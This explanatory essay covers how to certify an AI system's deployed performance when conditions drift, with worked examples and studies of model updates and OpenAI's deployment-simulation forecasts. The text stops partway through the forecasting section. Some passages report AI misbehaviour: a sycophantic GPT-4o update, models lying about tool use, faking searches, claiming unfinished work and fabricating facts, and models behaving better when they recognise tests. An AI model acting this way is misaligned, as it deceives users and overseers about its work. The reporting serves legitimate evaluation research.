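# Certifying how an AI system will perform in deployment when conditions drift

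## What is being certified, and why a test result ages

Certifying an AI system for deployment means stating in advance how well it will work in use, and backing the statement with evidence. The evidence usually comes from an evaluation, in which someone runs the system on a set of cases, scores the outputs and reports a number, such as the share of wrong answers. People then rely on that number for weeks or months after the evaluation, while the users, the tasks, the connected tools and sometimes the system itself change. Drift is any change over time in a system's measured performance or in the conditions that determine it. It can be gradual or sudden, and it can raise or lower performance.

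Researchers have given little attention to whether test results stay valid over time. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati et al., 2026) sorts 262 papers on validating AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and memory. It classes 105 under behavior and only 14 under validity over time. But a certificate needs validity over time too. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) defines external validity as whether the evidence extends to the people, circumstances, time periods and workflows of actual use. A good score on the test date does not establish external validity.

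### The parts of a claim

A deployment-time claim states that a named metric will stay within a set limit, for a named population and period, with a stated confidence. For example, an online shop might claim with 95% confidence that its AI support assistant will answer fewer than 8% of German customers' questions wrongly in every week from March through May. The metric here is the weekly share of wrong answers. The claim's horizon is how far it reaches past the last measurement, so if the shop last tested the assistant at the end of February, the horizon is three months.

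"The assistant is 95% accurate" states only a metric, so no later event could show it to be false. If a promise uses "on average" instead of "in every week", the assistant could run at 11% for two bad weeks and still meet it.

Evaluators already make claims of this shape about the most capable models. In November 2025, METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do on their own, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and looked six months ahead. Its metric was the "50% time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The population was the models OpenAI might develop in that period, and the limit was 20 hours, a level METR still considered too low for the catastrophic risks it was examining. METR measured 2 hours 42 minutes for the current model, projected growth forward many times, and took the 97.5th percentile of the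 projections, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It qualified this with "if trends hold" and wrote that it could not rule out a break in the trend. The percentile covers uncertainty within the trend but doesn't include the chance that the trend breaks.

### Two dates in one formula

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, write the performance of a model $f$ at time $t$ as an average over the cases that occur at that time:

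$$L_t(f) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_t}\,\ell(f, z).$$

Here $z$ is a case (a question together with its right answer), $P_t$ is the distribution of cases at time $t$, and $\ell$ is the loss, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A deployed system can also change, so we write $f_t$ for the system at time $t$. A test on date $s$ estimates $L_s(f_s)$, while a claim with a horizon of $H$ weeks is about $L_{s+1}(f_{s+1})$ through $L_{s+H}(f_{s+H})$. The test result carries over unchanged only if the process producing the data does not change over time, an assumption called stationarity.

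Suppose the shop's assistant gets 2% of delivery questions and 14% of refund questions wrong. In February, a quarter of the questions are about refunds and the rest are about delivery, so the overall error rate is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 14% = 5%. After a spring sale, half are about refunds, and the overall rate rises to 8%. The shop has broken its promise even though the assistant's error rate on each kind of question hasn't changed.

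Testing usually hides this because developers set aside a random part of their data as the test set, which gives the test cases the same dates and sources as the training cases. For AI that reads sensor data, *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) found that such a random split overstated performance in deployment by up to 0.41. The ranking of models on the random split also did not predict their ranking in deployment, so the split was unreliable for choosing between them.

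### Four things that can move a score

A score can change because of a change in the inputs and users, what counts as a right answer, the system or its tools, or the measurement method. In the formula, $P_t$ covers the inputs and the right answers, and $f_t$ is the system. The measurement method consists of the loss, the sample of test cases, and whoever marks the answers.

The spring sale is an everyday example of changing inputs, and ChatGPT's inputs have changed on a far larger scale. Gizmodo, reporting on OpenAI's research, put the share of messages unrelated to work at 53% in June 2024 and 73% a year later. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. A test set that matched how people used ChatGPT in 2024 would have given tasks the wrong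 weights for 2025.

The effect of such shifts is easiest to see when the model stays fixed. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on questions grouped by the year of the underlying text. On later years, both models did worse at predicting which papers a scientific article cites and better at answering questions about the news. In both tasks, older scores were worse predictors of the score for a new year. On a coding benchmark, the error in predicting next month's score was more than twice as large with a twelve-month-old evaluation as with a one-month-old one. The tests used dated benchmark questions rather than a product's live traffic, but their design rules out changes in the model as the explanation.

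Some shifts do no harm. If the assistant got 5% of delivery questions and 5% of refund questions wrong, the sale would not change its error rate. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) argues that an alarm should ignore benign shifts like this and respond only to a real loss of performance.

The right answer can also change while the question stays the same. If the shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14 on April 1, the reply "you have 30 days" becomes wrong that day. In a medical example from Podkopaev and Ramdas, a flu season changes how common a disease is, but a mutation or a partly effective vaccine can also change its symptoms. A model that learned the old link between symptoms and disease will then misdiagnose new patients.

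An example of the third source is an office assistant that loses access to the shared calendar after a software update. The service gets worse even though the language model inside is the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a real case from the spring of 2026, when the company lowered its programming tool's default amount of reasoning, shipped a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Users complained, but the company's internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the problem, and customers who reached the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected. A customer who recorded only the model's name would have had no sign of any change. Zhang and Esposito (2026) point out in *Reliability of AI Agents* that a vendor can update what it serves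 under a fixed name, so even an unchanged name is weak evidence that the model is the same.

The measuring instrument can change, for example when a stricter colleague takes over marking the assistant's answers. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, switched testing software and scored 14 existing models again. GPT-5's time horizon rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one GPT-4 version fell 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributed the differences mainly to the new tasks and random noise. Most new estimates lay within the old, wide margins of error, but comparing an old GPT-5 result with a new one would have seemed to show a large improvement. Separately, METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered recent models' results by up to 20%.

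These movements can cancel out. In Zhang and Esposito's study, an AI interviewer was improving, but the raw scores went flat when a stricter reviewer joined the team.

### Three summaries of the same numbers

Say the shop checks 100 answers a week for five weeks and finds 4, 6, 5, 3 and 7 wrong. The mean of these counts, 5, is the historical average, which is used as the estimate of present or future performance.

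A confidence interval is a range for an unknown fixed quantity, here the assistant's true average error rate. The readings have a standard deviation of $s = \sqrt{10/4} \approx 1.58$. The 95% interval is $5 \pm 2.776 \times s/\sqrt{5}$, or roughly 3.0 to 7.0.

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future reading with a stated probability, so it has to allow for the noise in that reading. *On the Connection between Concept Drift and Uncertainty in Industrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the general form as the forecast plus or minus $c$ times its standard deviation, with $c = 1.96$ for 95%. Five readings give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so 2.776 replaces 1.96 here as well. For next week's reading the interval is $5 \pm 2.776 \times s\sqrt{1 + 1/5}$, or about 0.2 to 9.8. The 1 under the root accounts for the new week's noise and remains no matter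 how many past weeks of readings the shop collects.

With a limit of 8, the shop's conclusion depends on which interval it uses. The confidence interval lies below 8, and a manager could take it as proof that the assistant will pass. The prediction interval extends past 8, so the shop cannot promise even one good week at 95% confidence. It could promise that the average of the next twelve weeks will stay below 8, since the same method gives a range of 2.7 to 7.3 for that average. This range is narrower because the weekly noise partly averages out.

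All of this arithmetic assumes stationarity. If the same five readings had come in the order 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, the average and both intervals would be the same, but the errors would be rising by one a week. If that trend continued, the next reading would be 8.

### Three agents with the same average

*Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three imaginary agents in an environment that drifts steadily away from the one they trained in. An agent's return is the total reward it collects in one episode, or run of its task, and all three agents have an average return of 10. The monthly values here are invented to fit the paper's description.

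| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Average | Month 6, if the line continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent 2 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Agent 3 | 16 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 10 | 1 |

A buyer choosing an agent for month 6 would want Agent 1. A buyer who tested the agents only in month 1 would have picked Agent 3, which was the worst choice by month 4. A buyer who went by the five-month average would have had no basis for choosing.

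Putting an interval around the average does not correct for the trend. Agent 3's 95% confidence interval runs from 4.1 to 15.9, well above its projected value of 1, because the calculation treats a steady fall as scatter around a fixed value of 10. A prediction interval based on the same assumption runs from −4.4 to 24.4, which includes 1 but is too wide to help anyone choose. Fujimoto and colleagues recommend forecasting each agent's trend and putting the prediction interval around the forecast.

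Still, the preference for Agent 1 depends on the last column, which is a guess based on the line continuing. The five months of data don't rule out the environment returning to its original state in month 6, in which case Agent 3 might score 16 again and beat the others.

### Why some limit on change has to be assumed

This difficulty affects any method that computes a guaranteed minimum from past data. Suppose returns can lie anywhere from 0 to 20, and Agent 1 scores 10 in each of the first five months. In month 6 it might score 10 again, or it might score 0. The method must give the same minimum in both cases because the past data are identical, and any minimum above 0 would be false in the second case. If such a drop is possible, the only safe guarantee is 0, which was known before testing began, and even fifty months of data would not raise it. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary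 MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) states the same conclusion for systems that make sequences of decisions: if the environment can change arbitrarily, future performance could take any possible value, whatever the past data.

Methods that make few assumptions do not escape this. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (2024) concerns coverage, the share of cases in which an interval contains the value it was meant to contain. It bounds the gap between promised and actual coverage, up to a logarithmic factor, by

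$$\min_{k}\,\bigl( D_k + \sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/n_k} + 1/n_k \bigr).$$

The method uses the $n_k$ cases from the $k$ most recent periods, and $1-\alpha$ is the promised coverage. More cases shrink the second and third terms. The first term, $D_k$, is the largest total variation distance between today's distribution and any earlier one in the window. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Including older periods adds cases, but it can raise $D_k$ and never lower it. The bound applies to the current period, so a forecast has to add any drift that happens afterwards.

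Every claim about performance in deployment rests on an assumption about change, stated or not. The strictest is stationarity, which Chandak and colleagues describe as fitting a horizontal line to past performance. Four others are weaker, but past measurements can only contradict an assumption about the future, never prove it.

- Bounded change per period: average performance moves by at most $\Delta$ from one period to the next, a case that Han and colleagues analyze, so after $h$ periods it lies within $h\Delta$ of its starting point.
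- A smooth trend: performance follows a regular curve over time with independent noise around it, as Chandak and colleagues assume, which excludes sudden jumps such as a faulty software update.
- A random walk: performance takes an unpredictable step each week with mean zero and variance $q$, the drift rate, so that in Zhang and Esposito's model the variance of a forecast grows by $q$ for every week since the last reading.
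- Continuing labels: someone keeps finding out the right answers for at least some cases after release, which lets Podkopaev and Ramdas leave the form of the drift unrestricted, at the price of getting an alarm once performance has worsened and no forecast beforehand.

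## How fast behavior moves after release

Which of these assumptions is reasonable depends on how the behavior of deployed systems has changed in the past. Detecting such change requires measuring the same system in the same way on at least two dates. Many studies compare a benchmark with real use only once, so any gap they find may have existed on the day of release.

Suppose the shop's assistant gets 5% of test questions wrong but 7% of customers' questions wrong on its first day. The shop can measure this two-point gap once and add it to later test results as long as the gap stays the same, but it has to keep measuring if the gap drifts.

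### Gaps that exist on the first day

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, recruited 400 users of ChatGPT and 400 users of Google's Gemini. The participants pasted thirteen prompts into their own accounts, where the chatbots can draw on a user's saved details or search history. The researchers also sent the prompts to the same two models offline, through the API with no user history. When the prompt asked for company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93% of the offline answers but only 35% of the answers users received. The answers users received varied more than the offline ones on all nine recommendation questions.

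Four of the prompts came from benchmarks, and on one medical question the users between them received all four answer options. The researchers had picked these questions because even the offline answers varied, so a typical benchmark question would probably show less disagreement. They also ran the comparison only once, and the difference between the two ways of using a model, 93% versus 35%, may have grown or shrunk since.

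The gap between a model's behavior through the API and on its website can also change direction from one model to the next. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another AI model played the user for 20 turns, and two research assistants graded each reply for flattery, escalation, harmful advice and similar behavior. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much of this behavior through the API as on the ChatGPT website. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the website showed more of the behavior. An evaluator who had used GPT-4o to estimate a correction for API results would have adjusted GPT-5's results in the wrong direction.

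### When users' prompts change

The largest attempt to measure how shifts in user prompts affect a model's performance is LENS, a framework introduced in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026). The data come from WildChat, a collection of a million queries to OpenAI models that people shared in exchange for free access between April 2023 and May 2024. Seegmiller and Preum kept the English prompts and grouped them by date, region and type of user (how early they joined and how often they wrote).

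The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) three small open models on each of 27 selections of prompts and answers, producing 81 models. In each of 192 tests, a model trained on one selection answered 100 prompts from another, such as a later month or a different city. A comparison model trained on data from the new setting answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The loss rate is the share of these comparisons that the first model lost.

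The table also gives MAUVE scores, which measure how similar two collections of text are on a scale from 0 to 1. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

| What differed | Settings | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The average loss rate was 73%. A loss rate measures how often one answer is worse than another, but not how much worse, so this figure does not mean that accuracy fell by 73%. If one model's answers always scored 79 out of 100 and the other's always scored 80, the first model would have a loss rate of 100% while being about 1% worse. Two equally good models that never tied would each have a loss rate of 50%.

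On the time axis alone, the older model lost 44% of contests and won 37%. Excluding ties, it lost about 54%, which is close to even. The disadvantage tended to grow with age. One model trained on the first four periods lost 53% of its contests in the eighth and won 30%. But the "months" in the study are twelve equal-sized batches of prompts, so these results can't be converted into a rate of decline per calendar month.

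The design also makes shifts over time look milder than the other shifts. In the time settings, the comparison model trained on everything up to and including the test month, so much of its data was as old as the other model's. In the other settings, all of its data came from the target group or region. The size of the shift doesn't explain the losses very well, since prompts differed less between user groups than between months, yet the loss rate was twice as high between user groups.

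LENS also doesn't compare an old model's score on its own month with its score on a later one. An assistant could answer September's customers as well as it answered June's and still lose to a rival trained on September's prompts. The loss rates are therefore better evidence about whether retraining would help than about whether a promised error rate still holds. They still suggest that the shop should worry more about launching in a new region than about serving the same customers for three more months.

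### A model left alone for months

A more direct record of aging comes from the bank ING. In *Prepared for the Unknown*, Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025) followed a model that predicts how much processor power and memory the bank's servers will need over the next two weeks. They used 16 series of measurements from February to November 2023, two from each of eight machines. For each series, they trained the model on the first eight weeks, tuned it on the next two, and then ran it without retraining. This isn't a language model, but measurements of actual use automatically provide the right answer two weeks later.

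Forecast error was measured relative to how much each series normally moves from one hour to the next. In 11 of the 16 series, forecast accuracy did not decline steadily. The error stayed roughly level in six of these, all for processor use, and jumped suddenly in the other five. On one machine, the error in the processor forecast rose sharply in the first weeks and then came back down, although nobody had changed the model. In the remaining five series, all for memory use, the forecasts gradually got worse.

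Even for one kind of model at one company, no single assumption about change fits every series. A trend line would suit the five declining memory series but would have done badly on the processor series that recovered, where a forecaster looking at the early weeks would have predicted very poor performance.

Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues also tried retraining only when a drift detector raised an alarm. Compared with monthly retraining, this cut the number of retrainings by half to two-thirds and changed the average error by less than 7% in 15 of the 16 series. In the other, the error was 19% higher. That machine had short, sudden changes, and the detector pauses after each alarm to collect new reference data.

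### Small movements in hosted models

Dated snapshots, versions of a language model that the provider undertakes to keep fixed, give companies that rent the model some protection against changes in its behavior. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) tested a snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 164 programming tasks in April and May, and again in August. The average score fell from 0.93 to 0.92, as three tasks got worse and one got better. That is reassuring, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.01, so a company that can tolerate a drop of only 0.03 would want a larger test.

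A fixed snapshot's performance can still vary with the time of day and the day of the week. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a GPT-4o snapshot the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in its performance. The study covers only one problem and one model, but a team that always tests on Monday morning could get results that don't hold for the rest of the week. Spreading the test cases over the whole week would reduce this risk without requiring more tests.

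Answers to political questions seem to change more over time. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers had chatbots score the same items every day in the weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026. For every model, scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day, so noise between runs can't fully explain the changes. After 25 days, four of the model settings' scores for presidential actions differed from their earlier scores by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average, which was less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points that separated them from other models on the same day. These figures include noise between runs, and the election may have made the answers less stable than usual.

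In medicine, where aging models could do the most harm, the repeated tests of chatbots are short or old. *AI in respiratory care* covers six chatbots that answered 60 yes-or-no questions a day for a week, with accuracy between 90% and 97% and no trend from day to day. A week is too short to rule out slower changes. AuntMinnie's *LLMs decrease in accuracy over time on radiology exams* reports a decline in an earlier generation that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google Bard. Both tests used exam-style questions, which are a poor substitute for tracking a diagnostic model's performance on patients over years.

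### Updates under an unchanged name

The worry that a hosted model can change unnoticed became widespread in 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. It also answered fewer sensitive questions, but got better at questions that require combining several facts. GPT-3.5 got better at identifying primes and worse at combining facts.

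Chance can't account for a drop of 33 points. The study also measured how often the same version changed its answer when asked again, and Kaplan (2026) reports the figures as 2.8% and 7.0% in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. If 7% of the answers change, accuracy can move by at most 7 points. Kaplan criticizes all the drift studies he reviews for not reporting the smallest change they could have detected.

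Both models made more formatting mistakes in code in June. The stronger objection to the tests came from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that these mistakes need not mean the models had become worse programmers. The newer GPT-4 had started to wrap its code in formatting marks, and the test counted only output that would run exactly as written, so correct code could fail.

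Who is right depends on the claim. The marks make no difference to a programmer who copies code out of a chat window, but if a company's software passes the model's output straight to another program, its product would have broken overnight, and "runs as written" would have been the correct metric. OpenAI conceded in July 2023 that performance might have worsened on some tasks while most metrics improved, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

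Two measurements can't show whether a change was gradual or sudden, but longer records often contain jumps. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT monthly. The model's score on a reading-comprehension test fell from 58% in March to 48% in April 2023. Across the tests, its behavior held steady through April and May, then changed again between June and July. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT models on the same materials-science predictions for 18 months. One update, on November 20, 2024, shifted the size of the prediction error by nearly half a unit within a day.

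A chatbot's behavior can also change on its website while staying the same through the API. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far chatbots endorse ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, Grok 4's scores on its website ranged from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33. Two weeks later, they were all between 70 and 75, though xAI had announced no new version. The mean through the API was 24.8 both times, so a company that checked Grok only through the API would have missed the change.

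An API's behavior can also change without the user changing anything. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same GPT-5 endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its balance of harmful and helpful behavior had reversed. The endpoint's name ended in "latest", so OpenAI had never promised to keep it fixed.

Some sudden changes in behavior soon reverse. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) describe their project, which asks chatbots the same questions every week. In September 2025, as Texas debated a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion, then returned to its normal refusal rate a week later. The results are preliminary, but a monthly test could easily have missed the increase.

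An overall score can also hide a sudden change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) splits a model's tendency to answer yes or no into separate components. Between June and August, one component halved and another stayed the same, though the model's name had not changed. The share of runs in which the model reasoned before answering also rose from 59% to 100%.

Reasoning settings can greatly affect a model's behavior. Kaplan trained two small open models on varying amounts of harmful medical advice. One of them reasons before it answers, and with reasoning on, it behaved normally until more than three-quarters of its training examples were harmful. Its behavior worsened steadily as the harmful share grew when reasoning was off. Such training is more extreme than a routine update, but a provider that lowers the default amount of reasoning, as Anthropic did with Claude Code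 in the spring of 2026, could still expose behavior that the customer's tests never showed.

Jumps are awkward for the random-walk assumption. Take a service that stays still for 19 weeks and moves by 10 points, up or down, in the twentieth. Its average squared movement is $100/20 = 5$ per week, so $q = 5$. Before adding measurement noise, a 95% prediction interval for the next week is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{5} \approx \pm 4.4 \text{ points.}$$

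The interval is much wider than necessary in 19 weeks out of every 20, and too narrow in the twentieth, when the jump comes. It therefore has the promised 95% coverage but misses every jump.

### Two regressions that release tests missed

Providers run many tests before an update, but these don't always catch a sudden change in behavior. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their doubts and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard evaluations had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and it released the update.

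In this case, the tests lacked the relevant metric. More questions of the same kind would have measured the wrong thing more precisely. The trial with real users didn't help either, because people may well prefer answers that flatter them.

Anthropic's case was different because the company hadn't meant to change its models. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. One of them, starting on August 5, at first sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31.

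A bug that touches 0.8% of requests is very hard to find with an ordinary test. Even if every affected answer were wrong, the overall error rate would rise by at most 0.8 points. A test with 1,000 questions and an error rate of 5% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95/1000}$, or about 0.7 points, so it could not reliably distinguish that rise from sampling noise. Anthropic added that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which made its evaluations even less sensitive. An average over all users is also a poor metric for this kind of failure, because a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to land there again, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

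### Complaints as evidence

In both cases users noticed the problem and complained, but complaints are an unreliable sign of drift because people also complain more over time about models that haven't changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and can vote that both are bad. The study used only pairs in which both models were fixed versions, with votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

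For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The increase also appeared when Chen and colleagues followed the same voters over time, so newcomers with higher standards can't be the only cause. The stronger model in each pair kept winning about as often in 2024, so people still agreed on which answer was better even as they found fewer answers good enough.

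Harder prompts could produce the same pattern, but the rise remained after Chen and colleagues controlled for language, subject and difficulty. These controls rely on labels because the voting records contain no prompt text.

If the shop had promised a limit on the share of customers who rate an answer as bad, a rise of this size would add about 5 points to that share over the three-month horizon. The shop could then break its promise even if the assistant were exactly as good as in February. Complaints are a good reason to investigate, as OpenAI and Anthropic found, but their number is a weak measure of how much a model has changed.

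### When a new model takes over

Replacing the model is the biggest change most deployed systems go through, and it doesn't reliably make them safer. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent four models 726 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and later sent the same prompts to the models' successors. The share of prompts that produced harmful content rose from under 3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19–20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 4–7% for GPT-4o to 26–27% for GPT-5. It fell from 63–72% to 50–60% for Mistral's Pixtral models.

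The sizes of these increases are somewhat uncertain. The paper's summary gives overall increases of only 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, which don't match the rates reported in the paper. The panel of human raters also shrank from 17 people to 12 between the rounds, and a different panel can be stricter. The newer GPT and Claude models refused fewer prompts outright, which is consistent with a rise but doesn't show how large it was.

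A trustworthiness score for one version of a model is weak evidence about the next. Yet Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *The Moving Target* that developers routinely carry the same score over from one version of an open model to the next, with no record of when it was measured.

Customers can't always choose when the switch happens. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) compares how much warning providers give. OpenAI's stated minimum for generally available models is six months, but on October 14, 2026 it announced that it would shut down a GPT-4.1 snapshot three months later, on January 14, 2027. Google states no minimum for stable versions, and from October 8, 2026 it routed requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8. Together AI, which hosts DeepSeek's models, may redirect requests to another model with three days' notice. With such a supplier, the shop's assistant could be running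 in April on a model the shop has never tested, even though the shop's claim runs through May.

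## Forecasting a new language model's failure rates before release

When a supplier changes the model behind the shop's assistant, customers keep asking much the same questions, even though the answers change. If the shop learns of the switch in advance, it can run the new model on its recent conversations and count the mistakes before any customer sees them. OpenAI developed this idea into a method called deployment simulation, which it published in June 2026 along with a record of how its forecasts for ChatGPT had turned out.

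### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model and removes identifying details.
2. It cuts each conversation right after the sampled message. The part it keeps is the prefix.
3. The candidate model, the one awaiting release, writes the next reply to each prefix.
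4. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking yet.
5. The developer fixes the instructions for an AI grader for each kind of failure, old or new. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast, which the developer can publish.
6. After the release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compares the results with the forecast.

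Suppose a customer of the shop asked where her parcel was, got an answer from the old model, and wrote back "Then I want my money back." In the simulation, the new model replies to that second message, with the old model's first answer still in the conversation. If the new model had written the first answer too, she might never have asked for a refund. The method does not capture such effects because it simulates only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

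Real conversations also help with a common problem in safety testing, which is that a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each conventional evaluation in the study.

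### The trial on four versions of ChatGPT

The study covers the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. It draws on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, around 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. All come from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of what OpenAI's models do.

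The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished work the model hasn't done. The same AI graders produced both the forecasts and the realized rates. If a grader consistently misses half of all harassment, the forecast can match the realized rate perfectly even though both are too low.

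The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. The team ran the simulation for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Because models fail far more often on these prompts than on ordinary ones, the researchers fitted a line between past models' scores on them and their real failure rates, then used it to forecast GPT-5.4's rates. This method works for only nine kinds of disallowed content. The second, the previous-rate baseline, forecasts that a failure will be as common in the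 next deployment as in the last, which takes no extra work because the developer already has that rate.

### Predicting the direction of change

In 27 cases across the three releases, both the simulation and the difficult prompts could be used to predict whether a failure would become more or less common. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). When the researchers added the failures for which no difficult prompts exist, the simulation was correct for 84% of changes of at least that size.

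Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so their scores tied at zero and could not predict a direction. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven times, a much smaller gap. The simulation has a real advantage on extremism because it still produced some signal there.

Neither method did much better than chance on small changes. In the 14 cases where the rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, predictions from the simulation were right 8 times and predictions from the difficult prompts were right 9 times.

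### Predicting the rate itself

A deployment-time claim needs a forecast of the rate as well as its direction. Here are some of the GPT-5.4 results, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | GPT-5.2's real rate (previous-rate baseline) | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
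| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. The worst miss was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It occurred 21 times as often as forecast. If OpenAI had promised to keep it below 10 per 100,000, the simulation would have shown a comfortable margin, but the real rate would have been three and a half times the limit.

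Over all 60 forecasts (20 failures for each of three releases), the correlation between predicted and realized rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This figure overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some failures are hundreds of times more common than others, and any forecast that roughly separates the common ones from the rare ones will correlate well. On the published GPT-5.4 rates alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous-rate baseline. The correlation would also be the same if every forecast were multiplied by ten.

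The size of a typical error is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 if the true rate were 10. For GPT-5.4, though, the previous-rate baseline also has a median error of about a factor of 1.5, and its worst error is about a factor of 5 instead of 21.

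The formal comparison came out the same way. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast $p$ by how improbable it made the real outcome of $K$ failures in $N$ replies:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\bigl[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\bigr].$$

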